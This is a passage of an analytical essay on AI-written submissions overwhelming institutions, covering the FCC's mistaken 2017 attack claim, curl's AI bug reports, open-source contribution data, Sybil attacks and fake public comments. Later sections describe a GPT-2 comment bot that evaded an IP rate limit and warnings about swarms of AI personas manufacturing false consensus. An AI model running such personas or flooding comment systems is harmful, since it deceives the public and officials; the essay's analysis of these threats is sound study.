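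Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, repeated the claim to Congress. In letters to House members that July, the FCC (2017) described a "non-traditional" attack by automated bots and declined to detail its new defences, saying this would undermine security. Later that month, according to GAO, the FCC's technology staff looked for signs of malicious intent, such as botnet traffic and foreign addresses, and concluded that they lacked the information and tools to tell whether the traffic was malicious. The agency did not withdraw the claim until August 2018, when the inspector general's report came out.

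### What the inspector general found

According to the FCC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018), the investigation found that the slowdown probably resulted from "flash crowd" activity after the programme, combined with faults in the system's design. The claim of an attack "was not based on substantive analysis" and contradicted the views of the agency's own expert on the comment system.

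The timing of the traffic is the best evidence that it came from a crowd. Nextgov's *FCC IG Says the Alleged Net Neutrality DDoS Attack Never Happened* reports that traffic surged when Oliver tweeted the link to the FCC's page and when the segment went up on YouTube. Investigators also looked for the usual signs of coordination, such as identical requests and large simultaneous waves, and found none. The FBI told them it had no intelligence of an attack. Gizmodo's *Here's the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack* reports that a security contractor who had been able to assess the traffic thought most of it came from a crowd.

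The FCC had very little evidence of an attack. The press release had referred to "our analysis", but when investigators asked for it in June 2017, the FCC's chief information security officer told them that nobody had written one. According to PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*, he said that "preliminary assessment" would be a better term. Staff had looked at the logs and noticed that many requests had reached the system's API, the interface other software uses to communicate with it, without producing a comment. Many of these requests came from the addresses of cloud computing companies.

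Both observations have innocent explanations that somebody should have checked. The FCC's own letters to Congress list the API as one of four approved ways to file a comment, so automated traffic there was not suspicious in itself. Oliver had also set up a short web address to help viewers find the right page, and according to High Tech Forum's *John Oliver's Attacks on the FCC*, each visit through that address triggered a request to the API. A viewer who followed the link but gave up when the page wouldn't load would presumably have left a request with no comment attached.

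Bray's point about milliseconds has a similar weakness. It would be good evidence if the requests all came from one source, but a large crowd also produces requests less than a millisecond apart. The television audience that Jung and colleagues studied peaked at 6,719 requests a second, or one every 0.15 milliseconds. To tell which had happened, staff would have needed to check the logs source by source. This would have been laborious, because the comment system didn't store senders' internet addresses with their comments, so staff would have had to match the times in two sets of records.

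The inspector general's case also has gaps. Logs and other material were "not readily available" to the investigators, according to Federal Times' *TV host, not hackers, initiated FCC system malfunction* (2018). A friend of Bray's told Gizmodo that the investigators never contacted Bray, which is surprising given how much of the blame he received. The investigators also found a small amount of anomalous activity and could not rule out individual attempts at denial of service, but they judged this activity far too small, next to the crowd, to have had any measurable effect. That seems right on the figures, and it means an attack does not explain the outage even if somebody did attack the site that night.

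High Tech Forum, whose article is strongly critical of net neutrality, rejects the distinction. It calls the inspector general's account "a legalistic word game", arguing that Oliver directed a huge audience at the weakest part of the system and the system failed. This describes the effect fairly, but the definition of denial of service depends on purpose, and viewers who wanted to file comments needed the system to work. The article also speculates that the programme coordinated with activist groups. Even if it did, organising people to send comments differs from organising them to stop others from doing so.

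### What the wrong label cost

The mistake did less technical harm than one might expect, because the FCC added capacity anyway. The system had failed on 8 May 2017, when it received about 249,000 comments, compared with a usual 10,000 or so. The FCC deployed more virtual servers within days, then sped up database searches and removed redundant steps from the handling of web requests. In June, even after some of this work, tests showed that the system became unstable with just 500 simulated users at once. On 12 July it processed at least 1.4 million comments without a reported disruption, and by December it could handle more than 3,000 simulated users at once. More capacity and better software fixed the problem, as one would expect if the cause was a crowd. The FCC also bought security monitoring tools and limited the rate of requests as a precaution against future attacks.

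The larger costs were to the agency's credibility. Inspectors concluded that the FCC had given Congress misleading answers, and in January 2018 they referred the matter to federal prosecutors because false statements to Congress can be a crime. The prosecutors declined to bring charges in June. Pai blamed Bray and said that he himself had not known the information was wrong. Commissioner Rosenworcel (2018), in *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel in Response to FCC's Inspector General Report*, regretted that the agency had to spend energy and resources "debunking this implausible claim". In her view millions of Americans had overwhelmed the system because they wanted to tell the FCC what they thought. (Some of the filings in the same proceeding did carry bogus names, as Next TV's *GAO* notes, but false names are a separate problem from an overloaded server.)

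The FCC called the event an attack in its press release and letters to Congress, but didn't handle it as one. It never classified the event internally as a cybersecurity incident, never referred it to the government's computer emergency team and prepared none of the documents its procedures required. These omissions would have been serious if there had been an attack. The FCC also didn't carry out the investigation that should have followed, which would probably have shown that the claim was wrong.

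The label also drew attention away from a failure that was easy to fix. Jung and colleagues distinguish crowds that a site can predict from those it can't, and this one was predictable. The programme had emailed the FCC's press office beforehand, and managers knew that a segment might be coming, but nobody told the technology staff, who might have been able to prepare. Oliver had also run a similar segment in 2014, and the comment system had trouble then too. Fortune (2018) reports that Bray had told reporters the 2014 trouble was also an attack, although Tom Wheeler, the chairman at the time, said that neither his officials nor the outside contractors had found one. If the FCC had attributed the first outage to Oliver's audience, his return to the subject three years later would have been an obvious reason to add servers.

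## Are AI-written submissions a denial-of-service attack?

The FCC used "denial of service" for a website that had stopped responding. People who apply the term to AI-written submissions usually mean that the website works but the people reading the submissions can't keep up. The comparison is common among academics and developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can offer to change. Both groups do receive more material than they can check, but it isn't settled whether "attack" explains why.

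### The case for the label

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, apply the term to survey papers, which summarise the research on a topic. They collected 10,063 computer-science papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2020 and 2024 with words like "survey" or "review" in the title. The yearly number kept growing, and faster from about 2022. So did the number of authors they considered abnormal, meaning those who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators. More than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a new software standard, came out within about a month.

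The flood of AI-written surveys has been called a DDoS attack because it uses up the limited attention of readers and peer reviewers. A researcher who needs a reliable overview of a field can't find it among the redundant surveys, so she is in effect denied a service.

The evidence that AI caused the growth is mixed. Lin and colleagues ran the papers through software that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written, and checked the trend with two more detectors. The two additional detectors' scores rose by 31% and 71% between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out. But they had also risen by 23% and 16% between 2020 and 2021, when hardly anyone was using a chatbot to write papers, so the detectors are probably picking up something else as well. Lin and colleagues also don't compare the number of surveys with the growth of computer science as a whole.

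Even if AI wrote most of the extra surveys, the suspected motives don't fit an attack. Lin and colleagues think some authors want citations or a longer CV. An author who wants citations needs other researchers to find and read the paper, and so gains nothing from making the literature unusable.

The term "denial-of-service attack" fits the curl project's case better. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on billions of phones, cars and televisions. For six years the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws. According to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), AI-generated reports cut the share of valid ones from about one in six to between one in twenty and one in thirty. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, examines one of the bad reports in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability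 reports* (2026). The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the AI had made up the technical records of it.

Stenberg's newsletter *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* describes a week in which curl received twelve reports through HackerOne, the platform it then used for them. The team confirmed none of the twelve, though some good reports arrived by other routes. The project stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026.

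A report like this takes very little effort to generate, while checking one can take the team hours or days. Attackers who flood a server with database searches exploit the same imbalance. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) lists three typical features of "slop", the common name for careless AI-made content: unequal effort, surface competence that hides a lack of substance, and ease of mass production.

Afroz and colleagues use "AI-DDoS" to describe how plausible but poor contributions affect a project's capacity to review them, but they don't claim that contributors intend this effect. In the online discussions they studied, developers mostly blamed people who wanted an impressive public profile to show employers. One developer suspected that some were building believable accounts to slip malicious code into software later.

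Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, extends the comparison to nearly every project that volunteers or scholars build together. He places the attack at the step where someone accepts or rejects contributions, such as peer review. His examples include Wikipedia, which now prohibits nearly all AI-assisted contributions, and arXiv, which has limited how often people can submit. He grants that AI also produces valuable work, including new mathematics.

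### What happened at curl afterwards

Reports to curl fell in the first days after the rewards ended, although some slop still arrived, according to *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. In March the project returned to HackerOne, which it had briefly left. Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that reports in April arrived at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities. If the share in mid-2025 was about 5%, the team was confirming roughly six times as many vulnerabilities a month as before. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) says that slop reports had practically gone by October. The project had received hundreds of reports in the preceding months, all of which involved AI.

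In May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. In his account of that month, *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he writes that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. About ten reports a day came in during one stretch in October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

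Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones because somebody has to verify the flaw, judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the bug first appeared and publish an explanation. The reports are also long, often hundreds of lines, and curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks people to explain problems briefly in their "own human voice".

Most reports still don't identify a real vulnerability. With twice the volume and a 15% success rate, the team was rejecting nearly twice as many reports as in 2025, though far more of the rejected ones now pointed to an ordinary bug worth fixing. Most of the confirmed flaws are minor. curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project according to its *Release presentation*, but as of May the project had not published a high-severity one since October 2023. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*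 (2026) that some newer findings depend on combinations of settings that hardly anyone would use. A valid report can therefore take up a day of the team's time without making any user safer.

The team can't ignore these reports. If it refuses to list a genuine vulnerability in the public catalogue that the industry uses, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will list it. Some of the developers also sell support to companies that expect secure releases. The team is a bit like a public body that has to answer every complaint, although no law requires it to.

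The reports could have improved because curl stopped paying for them or because AI models became much better at finding flaws, since the two changes came at about the same time. The models are probably the main reason. When Stenberg asked other projects informally on social media, more than two dozen, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend, and the end of curl's bounty can't explain what happened at Firefox. Poor work hasn't disappeared from curl, though. In October Stenberg described a steep rise in AI-aided code changes of mixed quality, some from people who apparently didn't understand what they had submitted.

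By autumn 2026, curl was severely overloaded, largely by accurate reports. This is much closer to a flash crowd than to an attack. Stenberg's request that companies using curl pay for more developers fits that reading, as does the project's move to handle minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help.

### Code contributions to 294 projects

curl is one project with an unusually large audience. Afroz and colleagues measured what happened more widely, using 294 popular and active open-source projects. Their data covered January 2023 to December 2025 and included about 1.2 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and 820,000 issues, which are mostly bug reports and requests. They removed accounts labelled as bots.

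They could not see who had used AI, so they trained a statistical model on the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, used it to forecast 2025, and treated the gap between the forecast and the actual figures as the likely effect of AI. Such a forecast is called a counterfactual because it estimates what would have happened otherwise. They also separated one-time contributors, who submitted exactly one item to a project, from recurring ones, who submitted more.

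| 2025 compared with the forecast | Everyone | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | +520 (+6.8%) | +497 (+6.9%) | +25 (+5.8%) |
| Share of pull requests accepted | −1.1% | −3.5% | −18.2% |
| Issues per week | −431 (−8.1%) | −453 (−12.4%) | +58 (+4.0%, not significant) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.4% | −8.1% | −10.3% |

The increase in pull requests is modest. An extra 520 a week across 294 projects raised the average project's weekly total from about 26 to 28. Some projects had much larger increases. Kibana, a data-analysis tool, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

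Recurring contributors sent about 96% of the extra pull requests, close to the 94% expected from their usual share. This seems unlike the hostile traffic that Jung and colleagues recorded, which came mostly from networks that had never contacted the server before. "Recurring" includes anyone who submitted twice, so a careless person with ten bad pull requests would count. Even so, the figures give little support to the idea that a crowd of outsiders caused most of the increase.

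The best evidence for a decline in quality is the acceptance rate for one-time contributors, which fell from about 50% to about 41%. But these contributors send few pull requests. On the study's figures, about 50 more of their pull requests went unaccepted each week than the forecast implied, or one extra per project every five or six weeks.

The results for issues went in the opposite direction from what Afroz and colleagues had predicted. They also failed a placebo test, in which the researchers reran the analysis as if AI had arrived in January 2024. A reliable method should find no effect at a date when nothing relevant happened. The test found none for pull requests but found significant effects for issues, so the number and completion of issues were already departing from their forecasts before 2025. Afroz and colleagues therefore treat the issue results with caution. They ran the placebo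 test only on the overall figures, so it did not check the 18% drop among one-time contributors.

The overall acceptance rate fell by about 1%, less than in either group, even though the mix of contributors hardly changed. This mismatch probably comes from forecasting each group separately, and it suggests that the percentages are rough. Recent submissions have also had less time to be accepted than those from 2023, which may exaggerate the decline. There was no comparison group without AI, so the estimated effect includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025.

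The term "DDoS" adds little to these measurements. Afroz and colleagues measured how many contributions arrived and how many of them projects accepted. They didn't measure how long contributors waited or whether good contributions went unread, which is what a denial of service would mean for the people using the system. Their evidence for those effects comes from developers' own accounts. One mentor described blocking contributors for the first time in ten years, and another said that several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout. These accounts are serious, but the researchers found them by searching for discussions of the problem, so we can't tell from them how common it is. When the team later interviewed project maintainers, it avoided the term "AI-DDoS" and asked neutral questions.

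### Surges in demand for government services

Schmitz and colleagues, writing about government services, use the more neutral word "flooding". Under their definition, which does not include motive, flooding occurs when AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents.

To find cases, they searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, with AI models doing much of the searching and a human reviewer checking the results. A case had to pass three tests:

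- There had to be a specific way in which AI could make the service cheaper to use.
- There had to be evidence that demand had changed in a way consistent with this.
- A government source or a reputable outside source had to attribute the change to AI.

Of the 2,288 services they considered, 84 passed. These cases span 11 jurisdictions and include 19 in courts and legal services, 10 in complaints to regulators and 9 in benefits.

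Submissions became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, with half showing both. In 87% of the cases, a chatbot wrote text that a person then submitted by hand. As the queue example showed, more complex submissions can delay an office as much as extra ones. The term "DDoS" describes this added complexity poorly because it suggests a large number of requests.

Most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith, though Schmitz and colleagues give no exact count. Some involved individual dishonesty, such as AI-generated medical certificates in claims for disability benefit in Brazil. A few involved organised campaigns that sent masses of freedom-of-information requests or challenges to voters' registrations. These campaigns come closest to an attack, although the organisers of a campaign that challenges registrations may care more about removing voters from the roll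 than about paralysing the office.

Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their study's design can't support a causal claim. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT. They also selected only cases in which somebody blamed AI, so the collection can't test whether AI was to blame. They argue that if AI were not the cause, officials in many countries and services would all have to be wrong independently. This is a reasonable point, but officials may give the same explanation because they read the same news, and they can be confident but mistaken about the cause of an overload, as the FCC's officials were.

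The strain has been moderate so far. Overworked officials have asked for bigger budgets and changes to their legal duties, but Schmitz and colleagues think services are unlikely to collapse outright.

### Friction as a way of rationing

A rival explanation involves no attacker. Schneier and Sanders point out that the difficulty of writing used to limit what institutions received, and this explanation extends their point to all the friction of dealing with an institution. People have to find out what they are entitled to, fill in forms, write persuasively, and cope with the stress. A chatbot can help with all of this.

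In the basic model, a person makes a submission if its value to her, b, is greater than the value she places on the time, money and trouble it takes, c. Suppose 1,000 tenants each have a complaint about their landlord, and the value they place on complaining is spread evenly between £0 and £100. If complaining takes an evening that each tenant values at £80, 200 of them will complain. If a chatbot reduces the time and trouble to the equivalent of £10, 900 will. The caseload is then four and a half times as large, although none of the tenants has a new grievance or any wish to obstruct the office handling the complaints.

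The average value of a complaint to the person making it also falls, from £90 to £55, because the newcomers are people who previously thought complaining wasn't worth an evening. An official would notice more trivial complaints and might conclude that people were abusing the system, even though everyone complaining in the model is honest.

In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an ordeal, such as a long queue or a tedious form, can direct public help to the people who need it most, because those who need it less won't bother. This works if the ordeal is about equally hard for everyone, but otherwise it keeps out the wrong people. A retired lawyer may find a form so easy that he files a claim worth £20, while a woman who struggles with written English gives up on one worth £500. A chatbot probably helps her more than it helps him, so some of the new demand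 comes from people the old system should have served.

Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 kinds of interaction where this may be happening, from insurance claims and patent applications to dating messages. This range gives some support to the friction explanation, because a single attacker is unlikely to be targeting both patent offices and dating apps. But the list is a collection of examples, and Narayanan marks many of them as unverified or as coming from companies with something to sell.

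Demand also rose when governments made services easier to use by means other than AI. Schmitz and colleagues cite an app for reporting problems to the city of Boston, which led to 33% more reports, and they note that online voter registration consistently raises enrolment. In their own collection, the most severe cases are mostly claims that are worth money and used to need legal or professional knowledge, such as objections to tax valuations. The friction model predicts this, because more people will have stayed away from a service that is valuable but difficult to use.

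The model's weakness is that it can explain almost any surge after the fact. To test it, a researcher would need to know how much AI had reduced the effort of making a particular submission and how strongly people respond to such reductions, and nobody has measured both for the services discussed here. The effort of writing also restrained people with bad motives. Courts could manage the occasional litigant who filed one meritless claim after another because few people had the stamina to do it. AI makes writing easier for those litigants as well as for everyone else.

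### Effort as a signal

Friction also provided a rough signal of how much people care, and Cabaldon worries about losing that signal. Chatbots can weaken it even if the number of submissions stays the same.

Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye measured this in 2025 with about 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short projects. Narayanan considers their study the best evidence in his collection. He reports that applicants who used AI raised their chance of a reply by 3.56 percentage points. This was a 51% increase, which implies a rise from about 7% to about 10.5%. The correlation between how closely a letter was tailored to the job and whether the employer replied fell by 51%, and employers paid more attention to applicants' past work. The economist Judd Kessler, whom Narayanan also cites, says applicants now need a tailored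 letter but no longer stand out by having one.

Employers can sensibly look at past work, but newcomers don't have any. A public body that responded similarly would end up favouring familiar senders.

How much the loss matters depends on what the institution wanted to learn from effort. An employer wants a keen applicant, and a politician may want to know how strongly residents feel. But an objector's effort was never good evidence for a planning officer deciding whether a traffic survey left out the school run. In open-source projects, newcomers' effort also helped mentors teach them. One mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues used to see from newcomers' code what had confused them, and complained that AI now "smeared" those gaps in understanding.

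The denial-of-service comparison leaves out this problem, because a web server doesn't use the effort behind a request to judge how much the visitor cares. More capacity would fix an overload, but an employer with a hundred extra recruiters still couldn't tell which applicants had written their own letters.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The label correctly implies that attention is scarce and that text now takes far less effort to produce than to check, whatever the sender's motive. Afroz and colleagues also take a useful warning from computer security, that turning a service off does not protect it. A project that refuses all outside contributions will have a manageable inbox, but it will also stop recruiting people who would have maintained it later.

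Calling AI-written submissions a denial-of-service attack mostly gets the intent wrong. Williams borrows a better category from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who wrote that shared projects have to defend themselves against "incompetents" as well as people who exploit them. The word is harsh, but it covers people whose contributions do more harm than good without implying that they intend harm. The term "attack" should apply only where there is evidence of a plan to obstruct, and few such cases are known.

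AI-written reports also differ from denial-of-service traffic because some of them are valuable. A server loses nothing when it drops a flood of fake connection requests, but curl would lose a lot by dropping AI-written reports. Every recent report had involved AI, so a perfect AI filter in October 2026 would have removed the reports of real vulnerabilities along with the mistaken ones. curl even sought more reports by enrolling in a free scanning service from the AI company Anthropic. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg recounts that an automated email arrived on 5 November with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. He thought that was a lot, but pointed out that curl had asked for the scan and that other people with similar tools would probably have found the same flaws.

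Finally, an attack ends, and the operator can then go back to normal. Institutions receiving AI-written submissions may have no normal to go back to. Stenberg expects no decrease for at least several months, and although one program may eventually run low on undiscovered bugs, there will still be plenty of people with a complaint or an opinion. The old workload also depended on many people not claiming what they were entitled to. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on the share of eligible people who have claimed in the past, according to Schmitz and colleagues. If AI helps the rest to claim, the department can return to its previous workload only by finding another way to deter them.

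## Sybil attacks: one actor under many names

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many. An office targeted this way can be wrong about how many people wrote to it, even if it has enough staff to read everything it receives. John Douceur named the attack in 2002 while writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers with many owners store files or do calculations for each other without anyone in charge.

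These networks rely on redundancy. A user who doesn't trust any of the strangers on the network can store copies of a file with five of them, and the file survives unless all five lose it. This works only if the five are separate parties. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, therefore distinguishes entities, which are the participants themselves, from identities, which are the names or keys that others see. If one hostile entity controls all five identities, it can destroy every copy at once.

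Douceur's model favors the defenders. Every message arrives, nobody can overload the network, and nobody has enough computing power to break the encryption. If defenders can't keep out false identities even under these conditions, they will do worse on a real network. Douceur calls participants who follow the rules "correct" and the rest "faulty", the standard terms, though he remarks that "honest" and "deceptive" might be better.

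### Four results about fake identities

Without a trusted authority to verify identities, a computer can either test newcomers itself or accept those that others vouch for. Douceur proves two results about each method.

To prove directly to a third entity that they are different, two entities must do something that one of them couldn't do alone. A computer might therefore set each newcomer a puzzle that takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, such as finding a number that makes a certain formula produce a result ending in twenty zeros. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with many times that participant's resources can pass the test many times. For example, a machine 50 times as powerful as the weakest one can present 50 identities.

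The second result is that the tests must all take place at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle, get one identity accepted, and then use the same machine to solve the next. Given enough time, the attacker can get any number of identities accepted this way.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose the network accepts any newcomer that q existing members vouch for. An attacker who gets q identities accepted can then use them to vouch for any number of false ones. Getting the first q accepted takes either q separate machines or fewer machines that are each powerful enough to pass the test several times.

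The last result is that when honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can pass one group's tests under one name and then another group's under a new name. If there are 1,000 honest members and each identity needs ten vouchers, the attacker can collect enough vouchers for 100 identities. Similarly, someone could join 100 residents' associations under 100 names if the associations never compared their members.

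These results mean that a system can survive fewer bad participants. Suppose a network works as long as no more than a third of its identities are faulty, so that φ = 1/3. If each faulty participant can present g = 10 identities, then by Douceur's formula the network can tolerate faults in only φ/g of its participants, or one in 30.

The formula slightly understates the share of faulty participants a network can tolerate, because it ignores that false identities increase the total. In a network of 210 participants, ten faulty ones with ten identities each would present 100 identities alongside 200 honest ones, which is exactly a third. The exact limit is φ/(φ + g(1 − φ)), or one in 21. Even with this correction, a network that seemed safe with a third of its members faulty can fail with about 5% faulty.

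Douceur concludes that a large network can't prevent Sybil attacks without a trusted authority. Without one, it would need participants with nearly equal resources, tests that happen simultaneously everywhere, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are faulty participants in the whole system. He also warns that some networks depend on an authority without their designers realising it. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on whoever assigns the addresses, and could become unsafe if they change how they assign them.

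### Writing letters as a test

*The Sybil Attack* opens with a remark by Judith Donath, who studied online identity, that some people claim one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create." The time and energy needed to write letters were the main check on one person writing to a public body under many names.

If a distinct and plausible letter takes an hour to write, someone working eight hours a day through a 30-day comment period could write 240, each under a different name. A program that takes one second per letter, running nonstop over the same 30 days, could produce about 2.6 million. Nobody designed the effort of writing as a check on identity, so nobody was responsible for noticing when it stopped working. In this respect it resembles the hidden authorities that Douceur warned about.

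The effort of writing was always a poor test of whether letters came from different people. ρ compares the attacker's resources with those of the weakest honest participant, and a lobbying firm with ten employees could always write far more than a resident who finds written English difficult. The effort also didn't stop people from sending the same letter under many names, since copying was already easy.

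Public bodies have an advantage over the computers in Douceur's paper, because governments already run trusted authorities such as passport offices and electoral registers. Agencies could require commenters to prove who they are, or at least that each is a distinct person. This would cost money, discourage some people and make it difficult to comment anonymously. Douceur's results imply that an agency needs some authority of this kind to count people reliably, but they don't settle whether it should try to.

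### The FCC's fake comments

The largest known case comes from the same 2017 net neutrality proceeding in which the FCC wrongly reported a denial-of-service attack. New York's attorney general investigated the comments and reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
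| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | More than 8.5 million | For repealing the net neutrality rules |
| One 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unidentified | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The 19-year-old accounted for about 35% of all the comments. That share would have let one person break a system that can tolerate only a third of its identities being false.

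The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. Its organisers hired lead generators, firms that collect consumers' contact details for marketing. These firms were supposed to attract people with gift cards and prize draws and ask them to join the campaign. Instead, nearly all of them "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the investigators' report (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). They copied names and addresses they already had and said the people had agreed. One firm used details stolen in a data breach and posted online.

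This is close to Douceur's problem with vouching, because the campaign relied on dishonest contractors to vouch that the people were real supporters. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, though it said the campaign's organisers had ignored red flags. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties.

Many of the fakes were easy to recognise. A program would build a sentence from, say, eight parts, choosing one of three similar phrases for each. That gives 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, but analysts who compared the comments could see that they all had the same structure. Schneier on Security's *‘Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns Are Coming*, an essay that followed the New York report, said the scheme was caught because it was relatively crude, and predicted that AI would soon write convincing letters, each with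 its own style and examples.

Removing duplicates would not have produced an accurate count either. Earlier text analysis had found only about 800,000 comments that were likely unique and authentic. If about 4 million comments were not fake, then some 3 million were probably form letters from real people. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different methods, but it suggests that a filter for repeated text would have removed several genuine commenters for each one it kept.

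### Machine-written comments in 2019

Two years after the FCC proceeding, Max Weiss tested whether a program could submit comments without such obvious patterns. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes the test, which targeted a federal consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in other states. The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and picked 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

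His program submitted these comments from an old laptop over about four days in October 2019. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the consultation received. He withdrew them afterwards and told the agency which ones they were.

Weiss then recruited people online to judge which comments came from a bot. He kept the 108 who could identify more obvious examples and showed each of them 20 comments from the consultation. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing.

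The website's only effective obstacle was a limit on each internet address, which applied regardless of what the comments said. The site stopped loading for Weiss's first address after 897 comments, so he sent the rest through 20 other addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and had no further problems. Such a limit is a resource test of the kind Douceur described, but it didn't stop Weiss because more addresses were easy to get.

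The judges were paid survey-takers, not officials, and they saw only comments under 500 characters. Weiss had also rejected about half of the comments he read, so in 2019 a person still had to read about two comments for each one submitted. Newer models have made this screening largely unnecessary.

The FCC case shows that false names were a problem before chatbots, but the investigators could look for repeated text. By January 2023, Weiss had shown that this method could stop working. That month, soon after the release of ChatGPT, the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) nevertheless thought the chatbot unlikely to bring novel problems to US rulemaking, given the existing safeguards.

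### Consent and AI in Southern California

The 20,000 emails about water heaters in Southern California may have been a Sybil attack, but there is too little evidence to say. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign, which he ran using CiviClick. According to Government Technology, CiviClick's chief executive told a trade magazine that the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If that is true, a response from about 4% of them would account for all the emails.

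According to Takemura, Klink also said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results in advance and met its targets early in two rounds of outreach. A contractor that promises a certain number of supporters has a reason to invent some, as lead generators did in the FCC case, but nobody has shown that CiviClick did so.

Whether this was a Sybil attack depends much more on whether the people named on the emails had agreed than on whether AI wrote them. Most coverage of the case has focused on AI authorship.

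| | The named people agreed | The named people did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote the text** | An ordinary letter-writing campaign | A Sybil attack |
| **AI wrote the text** | A letter-writing campaign with AI help | A Sybil attack that is harder to detect |

According to Planning Magazine, the air district found the emails' language patterns and metadata suspicious but did not definitively conclude that AI had written them. CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign. Press reports and campaigners' statements, including Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), describe the firm's platform as "AI-powered", as the firm does in its advertising, and say that it "generated" the comments. A reader could easily take this to mean that AI wrote these emails, which nobody has established.

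The only direct evidence on consent comes from the five people who answered the agency, three of whom knew nothing about their letters. The agency contacted 172 people, enough to estimate the share who agreed to within about 7 or 8 percentage points if they were randomly selected and all had replied. But 97% of them did not answer.

Evidence from other campaigns makes it more plausible that false names were used here, but doesn't show how common they were. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, and learned that the constituents named on them had not sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had not sent comments that regulators received in their names through Speak4, a different firm. Environmental groups and state lawmakers asked for an investigation into the Southern California emails, but none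 had begun when Takemura wrote about the case.

Money from an interested company is not evidence of false names either, since a company can pay for a campaign of real, willing residents. Green reported in October 2026 that Chevron had given $150,000 to the group behind the Bay Area campaign, which claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying the heater rules. The public may reasonably want to know who paid, but checking the residents' identities would not tell them.

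### Swarms of AI personas

Someone who responds to a consultation under 1,000 invented names needs only 1,000 letters, but keeping 1,000 false people active on social media for a year used to require a large staff. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns that AI agents could now do this work. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, and coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt to people's responses as they arrive, work across platforms and need little human oversight. A single adversary could run thousands of these personas.

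This is a Sybil attack in Douceur's sense, and the variety among the personas makes it harder to find. Detectors usually flag accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. Personas with different slang, photographs and posting times would not stand out this way. They could also build up ordinary-looking histories, so a long history would be weaker evidence that a real person owns an account.

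Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned about what they call synthetic consensus. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, so a swarm could make a view look popular in many communities at once and gain real supporters for it. They say this may happen under certain conditions, especially where platforms reward coordinated messaging.

The best-known earlier operation suggests that an operator with many false identities can still fail to reach or persuade most people. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of an operation that depended on human staff, and they may be right.

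A swarm could cause trouble for a public body without sending it any comments. Suppose 500 personas on local forums convince residents that all their neighbours oppose a new bus lane, and 2,000 of those residents then write to the council. Every letter comes from a real person who means it. The council could verify every writer's identity and find nothing wrong, because the false identities were on the forums.

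The personas are also hard to spot there. Schroeder and colleagues point out that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts too, and that attackers could train their agents to imitate it. They also expect some real people to be mistaken for bots, including people whose opponents make the accusation to discredit them.

### When false names do harm

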